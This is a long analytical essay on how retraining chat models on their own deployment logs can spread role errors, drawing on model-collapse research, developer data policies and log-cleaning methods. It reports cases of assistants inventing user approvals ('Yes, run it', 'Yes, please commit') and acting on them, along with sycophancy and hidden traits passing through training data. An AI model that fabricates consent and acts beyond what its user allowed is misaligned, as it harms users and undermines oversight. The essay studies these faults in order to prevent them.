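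Siding with the user would be a sign of confusion about who is speaking if the model lost track of who had made a claim, or mistook the user's claim for its own. The chair test suggests that the model does keep track. The chat version of Llama sided with the user on 97% of the colour questions. Because the two speakers' sentences have the same form, it could do this only if it could tell which statements were the user's, and a model that confused the speakers would score close to zero.

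Sycophancy is better described as giving the user's claims too much weight than as a change of belief. On this description, the model still recognises correctly that the user is speaking. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models endorsed a counterargument more often when the user raised it in a follow-up than when the models had to judge both arguments side by side. If the argument itself had persuaded the models, how it was presented shouldn't have mattered much.

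They found that casual feedback swayed models more than a formal critique did, even when the casual version gave no reasons. Casual writing sounds more like a user, and the role probes of Ye and colleagues responded strongly to style, so this may be a role effect, in which a model defers more to text that sounds like a user's. Politeness or patterns in the model's training data could also explain the finding.

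*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes excessive agreement from excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint, which a model can do without endorsing that viewpoint. Mirroring is closer to the echoing between AI agents, where one agent took on its partner's aims. In cases of mirroring, asking the model afterwards who first expressed the view would help separate deference from confusion about who is speaking. A model that names the user has kept the roles separate but is too deferential, while one that claims the view as its own has also misattributed it.

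Training on users' replies can remove the distinction between a user's claims and the model's own. During a conversation, a user's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia is tagged as the user's, so a model that accepts it can still report where it came from. That tag is lost once training has built the claim into the weights. The model will then give the claim to the next user as its own answer, and neither the model nor that user will be able to tell that it began as another user's mistake.

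## Repeated training on a model's own conversations

When a model repeats one user's mistake to another user, the mistake enters a new log, this time under the assistant tag. If the developer trains the next version on that log, the mistake becomes a training target. Errors about roles could spread in the same way. If one version's logs contain user messages that the model invented, training on them could make the next version invent more, and this could continue for as long as the developer keeps training on new logs.

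Researchers have studied loops like this mainly in models that write articles or generate images. The typical damage is model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over several generations of training on model output.

### How a rare outcome disappears

Suppose a model answers "Name a poet" with "Sappho" 1% of the time. A developer collects 100 of its answers and trains the next model to match their frequencies exactly. The chance that none of the 100 is Sappho is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model never names Sappho, and neither does any later model that learns only from its answers. If Sappho does appear, she can still disappear in a later round. The chance that she has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and over 80% after ten.

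This procedure doesn't favour the common poets. Sappho's share, averaged over many runs, stays at 1%, because she ends up as the only answer in about one run in 100. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved the general result that if each model learns only from the previous model's samples, one outcome eventually replaces all the others, and each outcome's chance of doing so equals its original probability.

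They also worked out how fast variety shrinks. With n samples per round, the probability that two answers differ is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/n each round. It halves in 69 rounds if n is 100, but takes about 693,000 rounds if n is a million. Random sampling alone therefore removes little variety per round from a large collection of logs. An error in 0.1% of a million replies would appear about 1,000 times in the next round, so it would neither disappear nor become dominant by chance.

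However, n is the number of examples of a single context, and some contexts are rare even in a huge collection. For example, few logs contain a background notice that arrives while the assistant's question is still unanswered. In such contexts, a model could lose either the right behaviour or the wrong one by chance.

### The first widely known result

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare events, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data. It attributes collapse to chance in sampling, and also to networks that can't represent the data exactly and training that doesn't find the best fit.

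The main language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and a set of Wikipedia articles. The model read each passage of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, and the next generation of the model trained on these continuations. A model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of 34. When later generations trained only on model output, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also kept a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor.

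In one example from Shumailov and colleagues, the prompt is about medieval church towers. The first model keeps writing about churches, though it gets the dates wrong. The ninth-generation model lists jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition didn't help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

The experiment was harsher than ordinary development in two ways. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so unlikely wording was already missing before the next round of training. The experiment also discarded all or nearly all of the original data, which few developers would do. The paper is often cited as a warning against training on model output, but it also argues that records of genuine human interactions with language models will become more valuable. Deployment logs are such records, at least on the user's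 side.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the effects of replacing old data and of adding to it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, training each generation of models from scratch. When each generation's stories replaced the earlier ones, test error rose, and it rose faster when the stories were sampled at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, error stayed level or fell.

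The models seem to benefit from continued training on a fixed reference. Extra data can't explain the whole benefit, because replacing the old stories with an equally large set of new ones still made the models worse, though more slowly. Human authorship can't explain it either, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories.

The team also proved a version of this for linear regression, where each model is a formula with d inputs fitted to T examples per round, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers. If new data replace old, the error after n rounds is

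E = [σ²d / (T − d − 1)] · n

If the data accumulate, it is

E = [σ²d / (T − d − 1)] · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Round i supplies 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of these 1/i² terms never exceeds π²/6, however many rounds there are.

| Rounds | Error if data are replaced (first round = 1) | Error if data accumulate |
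|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

This protection has exceptions. In the same paper, models that generated faces slowly got worse even with accumulated data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites Barzilai and Shamir for the point that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

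How far back the data go also matters. Seddik and colleagues simulated models that learned from only ten samples per round. When the samples came from the last few models, collapse took longer but still happened. When they came at random from the real data and all past models, only one run in 100 collapsed within 500 generations. A developer who keeps only the latest versions' logs therefore runs a greater risk of collapse, though older logs may contain faults that newer versions no longer have.

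### How much harm a small share does

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion, that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. Their result concerns a single round of training on a mixture. For linear regression with plenty of data, the error is approximately

E ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is now the number of training examples, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the synthetic answers are from the real ones. More data shrink the first term but not the second, so the error stops improving at p²c².

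At p = 1%, that floor is only c²/10,000. If σ² and c² are both 1, the developer needs 10,000 examples per input before the floor matters as much as ordinary noise. At p = 80%, the floor is 0.64c², which is 6,400 times higher. The claim about 1% is therefore true, but many projects would never reach the limit it describes. In the team's test on small language models, synthetic stories slowed the gains from extra data, and the team expected a plateau to follow.

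Both results can be right, because "collapse" means error that grows without limit in one paper and error that stops falling in the other. Gerstgrasser and colleagues find four meanings in the literature: unlimited growth in error, narrowing to a few outputs, flattening until all outputs are equally likely, and amplification of flaws from earlier models. A growing rate of role errors would be the fourth kind of collapse, and the theorems on sampling noise are least useful for studying it.

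### Where the theory stood in 2026

By 2026 researchers broadly agreed that a model trained only on its predecessor's output deteriorates. Ott (2025) proved in *Context Collapse* that, in two simple cases, collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or the developer retains them. Results were less consistent for mixtures of real and synthetic data. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites studies in which a small share of synthetic data did serious harm, others in which real data prevented collapse, and some in which synthetic data helped.

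Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, studied a case closer to deployment logs, where new human data arrive in every round. Suppose training is perfect and the developer adds μ human samples for each synthetic one. In their model, the probability θ of an outcome then stops changing when

θ = [τ(θ) + μθ₀] / (1 + μ)

Here θ₀ is the outcome's probability in human data, θ is the model's probability for it, and τ(θ) is the model's probability after the sampling temperature is applied. At a temperature of 1, τ(θ) equals θ, so the equation gives θ = θ₀ for any amount of human data.

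Lower temperatures change this. In an example with two possible outcomes and a temperature of 0.5, the rarer outcome makes up 10% of human data. With four human samples per synthetic one, the model's probability for that outcome settles at 8.2%. It settles at 5.1% with equal amounts of each, and at 0.9% with one human sample per ten synthetic ones. Fresh human data keep the rarer outcome from disappearing but don't restore its full share.

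Marchi and colleagues found that guaranteeing stability takes more human data than an earlier analysis had implied, and that the exact minimum is still unknown. In one version of their guarantee, the required ratio of human to synthetic data grows slightly faster than the number of possible outputs to the power 2.5. Ignoring constants, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need over 500 billion human samples for each synthetic one, so the bound is far too conservative to estimate what a developer needs.

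Adding fresh data to each round of training can also hide damage. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image generators for six rounds, using a fixed quota of real images each time and slightly altering some of the synthetic ones. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, and borderline images had taken their place. A developer who only counts well-formed turns in a chat log could miss a similar change.

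*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible. That seems too strong if the developer still has the original data and an earlier copy of the weights.

### Human questions don't anchor the replies

Under the usual loss mask, the model isn't trained to write the human messages in deployment logs. In an unedited log, nearly all the text it learns to write came from a model. So although each round of logs brings new messages from people, they don't serve as the fresh human data that the theory requires.

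The regression theory describes this case, since its inputs are real in every round and only the answers come from the previous model. The error still grows with each round if the developer discards the old answers. Shumailov and colleagues likewise prompted their models with the original articles, and the models still got worse. Human questions keep the range of topics wide, but to keep the replies from degrading, a developer needs replies from outside the loop, such as the human-written examples from the first round of fine-tuning.

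Users also react to the model's mistakes, whereas the real data in the theory contain no comment on them. When Claude wrote "Yes, please commit" on a user's behalf, the user objected, and the conversation log contains that correction. A developer who learns from follow-up messages can use it.

Because users respond to what the model does, they aren't the fixed source that Marchi and colleagues assume, and their text can lose variety too. For example, if an assistant stops asking before it commits code, users stop writing "Yes, go ahead". Later models are then trained on fewer real approvals and have less chance to learn how a real approval differs from an invented one.

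### Selection and temperature set the direction

Training on unselected samples from the current model produces an average update of zero, so any systematic change must come from something else, most obviously selection. For example, if a developer removes conversations with invented user messages, training lowers the rate of that error.

Selecting conversations for another quality can make invented user answers more common. Suppose a developer keeps only the coding sessions in which the agent finished its task. An agent that asks a question and waits may never finish because the user doesn't reply, while one that answers its own question carries on. If 60% of the sessions with an invented answer finish and 40% of the others do, the filter makes this rare fault about 1.5 times as common in the training data. The developer would not have intended this, and the selected sessions would look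 like successes.

A low sampling temperature can make an error rarer or more common. If the error is rare, the logs contain far fewer cases of it than the weights would produce at a temperature of 1. But if the error is the more likely of two continuations, with a probability of 70%, a temperature of 0.5 raises that to 84%. If the next model matches those logs and the product keeps the same temperature, the probability rises to 97% in the next round.

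Sampling at a low temperature should therefore remove accidental slips but make entrenched ones worse. The invented approvals in coding sessions may be entrenched, since they answer a question that is still open, and a low average error rate wouldn't rule this out.

Errors can also multiply within a conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes models that rely too heavily on their own earlier replies, so mistakes and stylistic habits carry over into later turns. One invented message might then lead to others in the same log, and all of them would become training targets.

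### Role tags don't drift, but their use can

In ordinary model collapse, each generation of a model rewrites everything it passes on to the next. Role tags are an exception because software adds them whenever it turns a stored conversation into training text. The tags are therefore the same in the hundredth round of training as in the first.

The end of a turn is marked less reliably. The software adds the end-of-turn token, but its position depends on the model's output. If a model writes a user's message inside its own reply, the software puts the token after the combined text and treats it all as one assistant message. The next model then learns to stop only after the invented message.

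Repeated training may also weaken the tag's influence inside the network. If the assistant's voice becomes more uniform over the rounds, style becomes a better guide to who is speaking, and the model may come to rely less on the tag. It would then do worse on the unusual messages where style and tag disagree. This is a guess based on the experiments on style and tags, none of which ran for several rounds.

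One proposed remedy for collapse could weaken turn-taking. Because a model is more confident in its own text, Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (*FORTIFAI*, 2025) reduced the influence of synthetic data with a loss function that ignores any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. They report that models could tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began.

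The end-of-turn token after a finished reply is among the most predictable tokens in a log. With a threshold of 0.9, the loss would stop training this token once its probability passed 0.9. If other training then lowered that probability from 0.99 to 0.91, the loss would not raise it again, and at a temperature of 1 the model could write past the end of 9% of its turns. Exempting special tokens from the threshold should prevent this.

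### When the users are programs

Logs are less useful as a source of human text if people write less of the user's side. Programs send some of the user messages, and people paste chatbot text into others. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, cite evidence of model text even in supposedly human crowdsourced annotations.

The user tag doesn't help a developer estimate the share of model text. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies of collapse give no method for telling whether an unlabelled collection contains model text. Simulated conversations can also look convincing. In *DialogueForge* (2025), two models simulated six-turn dialogues between a person and a chatbot with pass rates above 90%, slightly higher than for real conversations, although their quality declined as the conversations grew longer.

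Wu and colleagues show why the source of the text matters more than the number of models involved. They draw models as points in a network, with an arrow from each model to those that learn from it. Whether a model collapses depends on whether the models feeding it have a path back to a stable source, such as natural data. In one of their examples, a model collapses even though it learns from a stable source, because it also learns from a model that trains only on itself. By this reasoning, a borrowed log is safe if the model that wrote it kept learning from real data, and a program posing as a user is a problem mainly when nothing outside the loop corrects the model behind it.

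More model-written user text could even help the model tell roles apart, because it makes style a less reliable cue than the role tag, but only if the simulated user stays in its role. The objection therefore weakens the claim that logs preserve variety more than the claim that they preserve role boundaries.

### A toy model of role errors

The following formula is an illustration and not a finding. Let eₜ be the share of turns with a role error in round t, such as an invented user message. The share in the next round is

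eₜ₊₁ = b + gλ(1 − f)eₜ

The base rate b covers errors that would occur even without faulty logs, for example because the harness confuses the model. The amplification g is the number of errors that training produces for each one in the logs, including the effects of temperature and of selection for other qualities. λ is the share of the training data that comes from logs, and f is the share of faulty logs that the developer filters out.

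Suppose b is 0.1%, g is 1.5, λ is 0.8 and the error rate starts at 0.1%. The table gives the rate in percent.

| Round | No filter | 20% of faulty logs removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Long run | Keeps rising | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The multiplier gλ(1 − f) determines the outcome. Without a filter it is 1.2, and each increase in the rate is larger than the last. If it is below 1, the rate settles at b / (1 − gλ(1 − f)). Removing just over a sixth of the faulty logs is enough to keep the rate from rising indefinitely, but it can still settle at 25 times the base rate, as the middle column shows. After five rounds, a developer in that situation would see a rate of 0.54% and might not realise that most of the rise was still to come.

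In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) derived a similar condition from a proper theory. Their "local amplification factor" measures how strongly retraining magnifies a disturbance from synthetic data. If a single model trains on its own output, a factor below 1 guarantees that small disturbances die out. They tested the theory on simple artificial data and on images, so their results support the form of the toy model but don't provide a value for g in chat.

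The conclusion depends on g, which nobody has measured for role errors. If g is 0.5, the rate settles below 0.17% even without a filter. That value is quite possible, because a log with one invented message usually also contains many turns that end properly. The formula also treats g as a constant, but temperature alone could make g small for accidental slips and large for entrenched ones. Nor can the formula hold indefinitely, since without a filter it would give a rate above 100% after 29 rounds.

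The value of f is also limited because some traits pass between models through data that show no sign of them. Xie and Hu describe research on "subliminal learning", in which a teacher model that was fond of owls generated data unrelated to owls. A student trained on this data became fond of owls too, but only if it started from the same base model as the teacher. Successive versions of an assistant often share a base, so a filter that removes every visible role error might still leave hidden traits in the data. Nobody seems to have tested whether role habits spread this way, or whether such traits survive several rounds of training.

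### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have retrained a chat model on its own dialogues over several rounds and measured its role behaviour. *ConsistentChat* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations that differ in consistency, but the replies come from other models and there is only one round of training.

Shabgahi and colleagues provide a better template. They retrained Llama and Gemma models over six stages, each time regenerating the earlier data and adding a new portion of human text. The human share fell from 100% to 50%, then 33%, and eventually about 17%. They measured knowledge, grammar and reasoning, but did not look at roles. Collapse wasn't reliably visible in fewer than six stages, so finding no effect after two or three rounds of a chat experiment would prove little.

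A single round would be enough for a first estimate of g. The researcher would insert invented user messages into 0%, 1%, 2% and 4% of the assistant turns in a set of clean logs, train a separate copy of a small chat model on each version, and count the errors each copy makes. If the copies made errors in 0.1%, 1.3%, 2.5% and 4.9% of turns, the points would lie on a line with an intercept b of 0.1% and a slope gλ of 1.2. If the points formed a curve instead, the toy model would be too simple. Repeating the test at several temperatures, and with only successful sessions kept, would show which step amplifies the errors.

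Zhang and colleagues used a similar shortcut for their generators, forecasting six rounds from separate single-round measurements. The predicted risk of collapse was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten simple generators, and by 16.4 points for the tenth, whose behaviour drifted between rounds. A single-round estimate of g would therefore need checking against at least one full run.

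In a full run, the user's messages are difficult to supply. Old logs contain real opening messages, but the later user messages respond to replies that the new model never gave. Paying people to talk to every generation of the model would be best. A simulator trained on real users' messages would be cheaper, but it would have to stay the same across generations so that any drift came from the assistant.

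The run should last at least six rounds and compare four conditions: with and without the original human-written replies, and with and without the removal of faulty logs. After each round, the researcher would let the model run past its end-of-turn token, count the messages it invents, and check whether it follows them. The tests should also include uncommon situations that the first model handles well, such as a pasted transcript that ends with a request, because resampling could remove the right response to these while barely changing the overall error rate.

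Telling the filtered and unfiltered versions apart early on requires a large sample of turns. In the toy model, their error rates after one round are 0.16% and 0.22%. Over 10,000 turns that is 16 errors against 22, which could easily be chance. Over 100,000 turns it is 160 against 220, a gap of about three standard errors. By the fifth round the gap is wide enough that 10,000 turns would be sufficient. The error rate should rise by more each round if the multiplier is above 1, and by less each round if it is below 1. In the second case, the researcher could estimate the final rate well before the last round.

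## How developers select and clean conversation logs

The conversations a developer trains on and what it removes from them beforehand affect how quickly role errors build up from one model version to the next. Users make the first selection through their privacy settings.

### Whose conversations companies may use

OpenAI trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns this off, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions from personal accounts if the user allows it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, but ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, quotes a version of Anthropic's privacy policy that permits training "unless you opt out". Like OpenAI, Google trains on Gemini conversations by default, according to BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*. Meta announced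 in April 2025 that it would train on what people in the European Union ask its assistant, Meta AI.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company does not train on data from business accounts or its API, which programmers use to build on its models, unless the customer opts in. Anthropic has the same default for its commercial products.

| Conversation | OpenAI may train on it? | Anthropic may train on it? |
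|---|---|---|
| Personal account | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user allows it |
| Business account or API | Only if the customer opts in | Only if the customer opts in or sends feedback |
| Temporary or incognito chat | No | No |
| Personal chat with a rated reply, training switched off | Yes, the whole conversation | Yes, the whole conversation |
| Other exceptions when training is off | Sessions in a cybersecurity access programme | Chats flagged for safety review, including to train safety models |

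The business exemption limits what a model can learn about roles. Companies that build on the API write their own system prompts and harnesses, and some put several agents into one conversation. Role tags matter most in these settings, but by default the logs are not used for training. Logs from coding agents on personal plans provide some of the missing examples.

Some permitted logs are also incomplete. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connectors, which link Claude to services such as Google Drive, unless someone copied it into the conversation. Suppose Claude reads a spreadsheet through a connector and replies that the budget is £48,000. Training on that log without the spreadsheet teaches the next model to supply a figure that should have come from a tool. Developers could mask such replies, but only if they had a record of what was missing.

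According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, users who turn training off keep their stored chats out of future training runs, but not out of runs already started or models already trained.

These terms cover what data companies may use, but the companies disclose much less about what they did use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists data from users who had opted in, along with web pages, licensed data, contractors' work and text generated inside the company. OpenAI says that further training on people's conversations improves ChatGPT, but doesn't say how much of this data it uses.

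### People who read the conversations

In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. The ChatGPT reviewers don't see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user.

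Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that reviewers check whether a reply answers the prompt and look for flattery, condescension, emojis and "AI-speak". Their guidelines allow ChatGPT to write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...".

Developers can read and rate a conversation without training on it. OpenAI could use a rating only to measure a model. It could also use many ratings to train a reward model, or to pick logged replies for the next model to imitate. Only the last use trains a model to write the logged words, including any that belong to the user.

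It is unclear from these accounts which of these OpenAI does. Cox describes contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, while Tech Times UK describes the work as evaluation. OpenAI's help page on consumer data lists improving model performance, which covers all three uses, as one reason staff and service providers may read chats.

The rule about chefs is directly relevant to roles because it penalises replies in which the assistant speaks as someone with a human life. None of the reported criteria covers invented user messages. One reviewer also said that the instructions keep changing and often conflict, so ratings from different months may not be comparable enough to train on together.

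### One log on its way into training

Suppose Priya uses her personal account to ask a coding assistant to tidy a customer database. The assistant prepares the change and asks, "Shall I run it?" The harness then inserts a notice, under the user tag, that a background test has finished. The assistant writes "Yes, run it", runs the change and reports success. Priya objects that she never agreed, and the assistant apologises and restores the database.

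The log passes the consent check because Priya has allowed training. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company then separates such chats from the user's ID. This protects Priya but makes testing harder. When Naous and colleagues divided WildChat into training and test sets, they used scrambled internet addresses to keep each person's conversations in one set. A developer who discards every identifier can't do this. Assigning each user a random code would solve the problem but reduce privacy somewhat.

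Developers next remove personal details. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a small model that labels names, addresses, account numbers and similar details so that software can replace them with placeholders. OpenAI itself uses a fine-tuned version. On a standard test, the released model finds 98% of such details, and 94% of what it marks is correct. If a log contains ten such details and the misses are independent, the model has about an 18% chance of missing at least one.

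Placeholders can also erase the difference between speakers. In OpenAI's example, an email greets Jordan and ends with Maya Chen's signature, and the filter replaces both names with the same placeholder. In a group chat where names are the only labels, nobody could tell who said what after this change. Numbering the placeholders would keep people apart but make them easier to identify. OpenAI warns that the filter can remove too much when there is little context. This might affect a short reply like "I'm Claude", since Claude is also a person's name. Any placeholder left under the assistant tag becomes a training target unless the developer excludes it from the loss.

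Deduplication removes repeated text. Naous and colleagues used it to reduce WildChat's 478,498 English conversations to 384,336. Software that compares single messages rather than whole conversations can remove useful examples of roles. "Yes, go ahead" appears in many logs, and deleting the copies would remove real approvals, whose effect depends on who wrote them. Software that ignores role tags might also delete an assistant's answer that a user pasted back, which is one of the few natural cases where the role tag doesn't match the writing style.

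A quality filter that selects for completed tasks would probably keep Priya's log because the assistant ran the change, but one that selects for satisfied users would drop it, along with Priya's correction. A role check should find "Yes, run it" in the assistant's text. If the check misses it, the usual loss mask makes that line a training target. The developer then mixes the log with other data, which includes a growing amount of synthetic data, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*.

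| Step | What OpenAI and Anthropic document | What open research adds |
|---|---|---|
| Consent check | Settings and exceptions | Little, since researchers mostly use public collections |
| Removal of personal data | Filtering, and OpenAI's released model | Little that concerns roles |
| Deduplication | That they do it | Methods and counts, as in the WildChat work |
| Quality selection | Filtering or classification, without criteria for chats | Reward scores and signs of user satisfaction |
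| Role checks | Nothing | Searches for wrong labels, and judge models |
| Loss mask | Nothing | Several masks, with their effects on benchmarks |
| Mixing | Kinds of data, without shares | Full recipes for some open models |

The two most important details the companies omit are the loss mask and the share of training data that comes from logs. Outsiders need the mask to tell whether a model was trained to write users' messages. They need the share because a company that says it trains on conversations could mean one example in a thousand or most of its fine-tuning data, and the risk of passing on an error would be very different in each case. The companies also don't disclose how old the logs are, or whether they train on every reply in a conversation or only some.

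### Recording who wrote each turn

A developer can record details that the role tag leaves out, including whether a person, a program or a model wrote each message, which version of the model was used, whether a programmer supplied the opening words, and why generation stopped. The developer can also keep the exact tokens the model read.

Nobody seems to have tested whether such records help a model handle roles better. They could help by exposing faults that are otherwise ambiguous. In Priya's log, the record would show that the harness wrote the notice. The developer could then put the notice under a system tag before training, if the new harness will tag such notices the same way when the model is in use.

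The author fields take up almost no space, but the token strings can be large. If a product handles ten million turns a day and the model reads 10,000 tokens in each, storing every token in four bytes takes 400 gigabytes a day. Storing only the changes between turns would reduce this greatly. However, the records don't show whether a message that Priya sent contains text she copied from a chatbot. Recording whether she typed or pasted the text would help, but would mean monitoring users more closely.

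### Removing flipped and invented turns

Searching for headings such as "Human:" takes little compute but would miss text without a heading, such as "Yes, run it". A judge model can classify text by its meaning, but it makes mistakes. In Luo and Laban's experiment, a judge flagged at least 3% of conversations in which human annotators had found no echoing.

Invented user messages are probably rare in logs, so even a judge with a low false alarm rate can discard mostly clean logs. Suppose one log in 1,000 contains an invented user message, and a judge catches 90% of these but also flags 3% of clean logs. Out of a million logs, it flags 900 faulty ones and 29,970 clean ones, so about 97% of the logs the developer discards are clean. Losing 3% of the data does little harm in itself, but the judge would probably flag role play and pasted transcripts, which models need practice with, more often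 than ordinary chats.

The product's own records are a better check because they show whether Priya pressed send. Developers can use them to establish, without judging style, that she never approved the change. This works only for logs that include these records.

Dropping the entire log also discards its most useful part, the assistant's apology. A developer could instead mask "Yes, run it" and everything the assistant did because of it, and keep the apology as a training target. This would train the model to recognise that an approval wasn't real, though the masked mistake would stay in its context. No published experiment compares this masking with dropping the log.

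Developers can screen a simulated user before using it to generate synthetic dialogues. Naous and colleagues built a test for this from 2,000 questions. In one, the simulated user asks who sang "I'm a Nut", and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and offers to talk about unusual instruments instead. The simulated user passes if it sticks to its question. Some real people would accept the offer, so a perfect score isn't necessarily realistic, but a simulated user that accepts every suggestion is likely to echo the assistant in a long dialogue.

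### Correcting names and replacing old replies

To replace "ChatGPT" with the new model's name, a developer has to change only the replies in which the assistant describes itself, in every language the logs contain. If the developer replaced every mention, a log in which a user asked who makes ChatGPT would say that OpenAI makes the new model. The developer should make these corrections after deduplication, which might otherwise reduce 100 identical corrections to one.

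The improvement between Kimi's versions shows that developers can reduce this fault quickly, although Kimi's developer may have used a method other than correcting names. Correcting names takes little work, but it leaves the other model's style in place and doesn't improve turn-taking. For logs from a company's own earlier versions, it may be simpler to put the current name in the system prompt, so that the model learns to read its name there.

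A more thorough method is to replace the old replies by keeping the users' messages and having the current model answer them again. The main evidence for doing this is that imitating weaker models' logged replies harmed Qwen3-4B. Because the model's own weights produce the new replies, training on them should also limit drift towards a predecessor's style.

Regenerating replies can break the conversation. If the new assistant waits for Priya's approval, her objection no longer makes sense. The developer can avoid this by regenerating one reply at a time, keeping the original conversation before it as masked context and dropping everything after it. A log with 20 replies then needs 20 new generations. Replies that depend on tools are harder, because the database has changed since the original session and the developer would need a copy of its earlier state. Imitating the new replies without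 selecting among them would also have no effect on average, so the developer needs a way to pick the good ones.

### Making style a worse clue than the tag

A developer can rewrite some users' messages in an assistant's polished style and some assistant messages in a user's casual style, leaving the speaker tags unchanged. The developer should use the rewritten assistant messages only as context, not as training targets, because otherwise the model would learn to answer in the casual style. The next reply should also depend on who was speaking, because otherwise the model could predict it without using the tags.

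The toy classifier of tag and style gives an estimate of how many rewrites this might take. If tag and style conflict in a share q of its training messages, the first training step changes the tag weight and the style weight in the ratio 1 to 2(1 − 2q). At q = 25%, the two weights initially grow equally fast, and at q = 50%, the style weight does not change in that step. A real model could need far fewer rewrites, because later training concentrates on the conflicts it gets wrong.

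This measure has the best experimental support of any here. In small experiments on system and user messages, Wang, Jiang and colleagues greatly improved accuracy by swapping the two messages' contents in some training examples, but the model then relied on position instead. A developer who tries this on chat logs should also vary the length and order of messages. Rewriting adds cost, and the rewriting model may leave its own patterns in the text, which would give the next model a new clue to who is speaking.

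### Finding text that a model wrote

If provenance records are missing, a developer can look for statistical signs of model-written text. *SynthSentry* measures three of them: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases become rarer, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Disagreement tends to be lower for model-written text. It then computes how far a collection lies from known human text:

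s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f contains the three measurements, μ contains their averages in human text, and Σ describes how much they vary there, individually and together. If the measurements were independent and lay 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from the human averages, s would be √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The developer removes the highest-scoring batches until the rest falls below a threshold.

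The threshold for flagging text as synthetic is difficult to set. A simple version raised about four times as many false alarms as intended on naturally repetitive human writing, such as legal documents and source code, before the calibration method changed. In a small fine-tuning test, the synthetic text didn't reduce accuracy, so the test couldn't show that removing it helps. The test did show a risk in also removing text that wasn't synthetic.

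Chat logs pose two more problems. The method needs human text from before language models were common, but that text includes no messages to today's chatbots, so ordinary prompts might look abnormal. It also scores batches, while a developer checking roles needs results for single messages, and a message like "Yes, run it" is too short for any of these statistics. The method would be more useful for estimating how much of the text in user turns now comes from programs. Model-written user text can make the role tag more informative, so labelling batches that contain it is safer than deleting them.

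### Testing before and after

A developer can check the combined effect of these steps by running the same tests on the model before and after it trains on logs.

| Ability | Test | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | The three-dash message from Austin's Nerdy Things, plus conversations where a background notice follows an unanswered question | Replies that contain an invented user message |
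| Role boundary | The number-guessing game from Li and colleagues, with the same announcement under the user tag and the assistant tag | Games in which the model plays the wrong part |
| Self-attribution | The 150 neutral descriptions from Li and colleagues, in each slot | How often the model claims the text in each slot |
| Named identity | The 32 short prompts from the LessWrong test of 102 models, in English and Chinese | Replies with the wrong name or developer |

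The background notice is a new test based on the coding cases, and the other tests are published. The developer should run the game with rules that the starting model already handles, because if the model fails before training, the game can't reveal damage from training. The developer should also repeat the game with announcements in a user's style and an assistant's style, to check whether the model still relies on the tag when the style conflicts with it. The template has to stay the same in every run, including any empty reasoning block, and the developer should remove the test questions from the logs.

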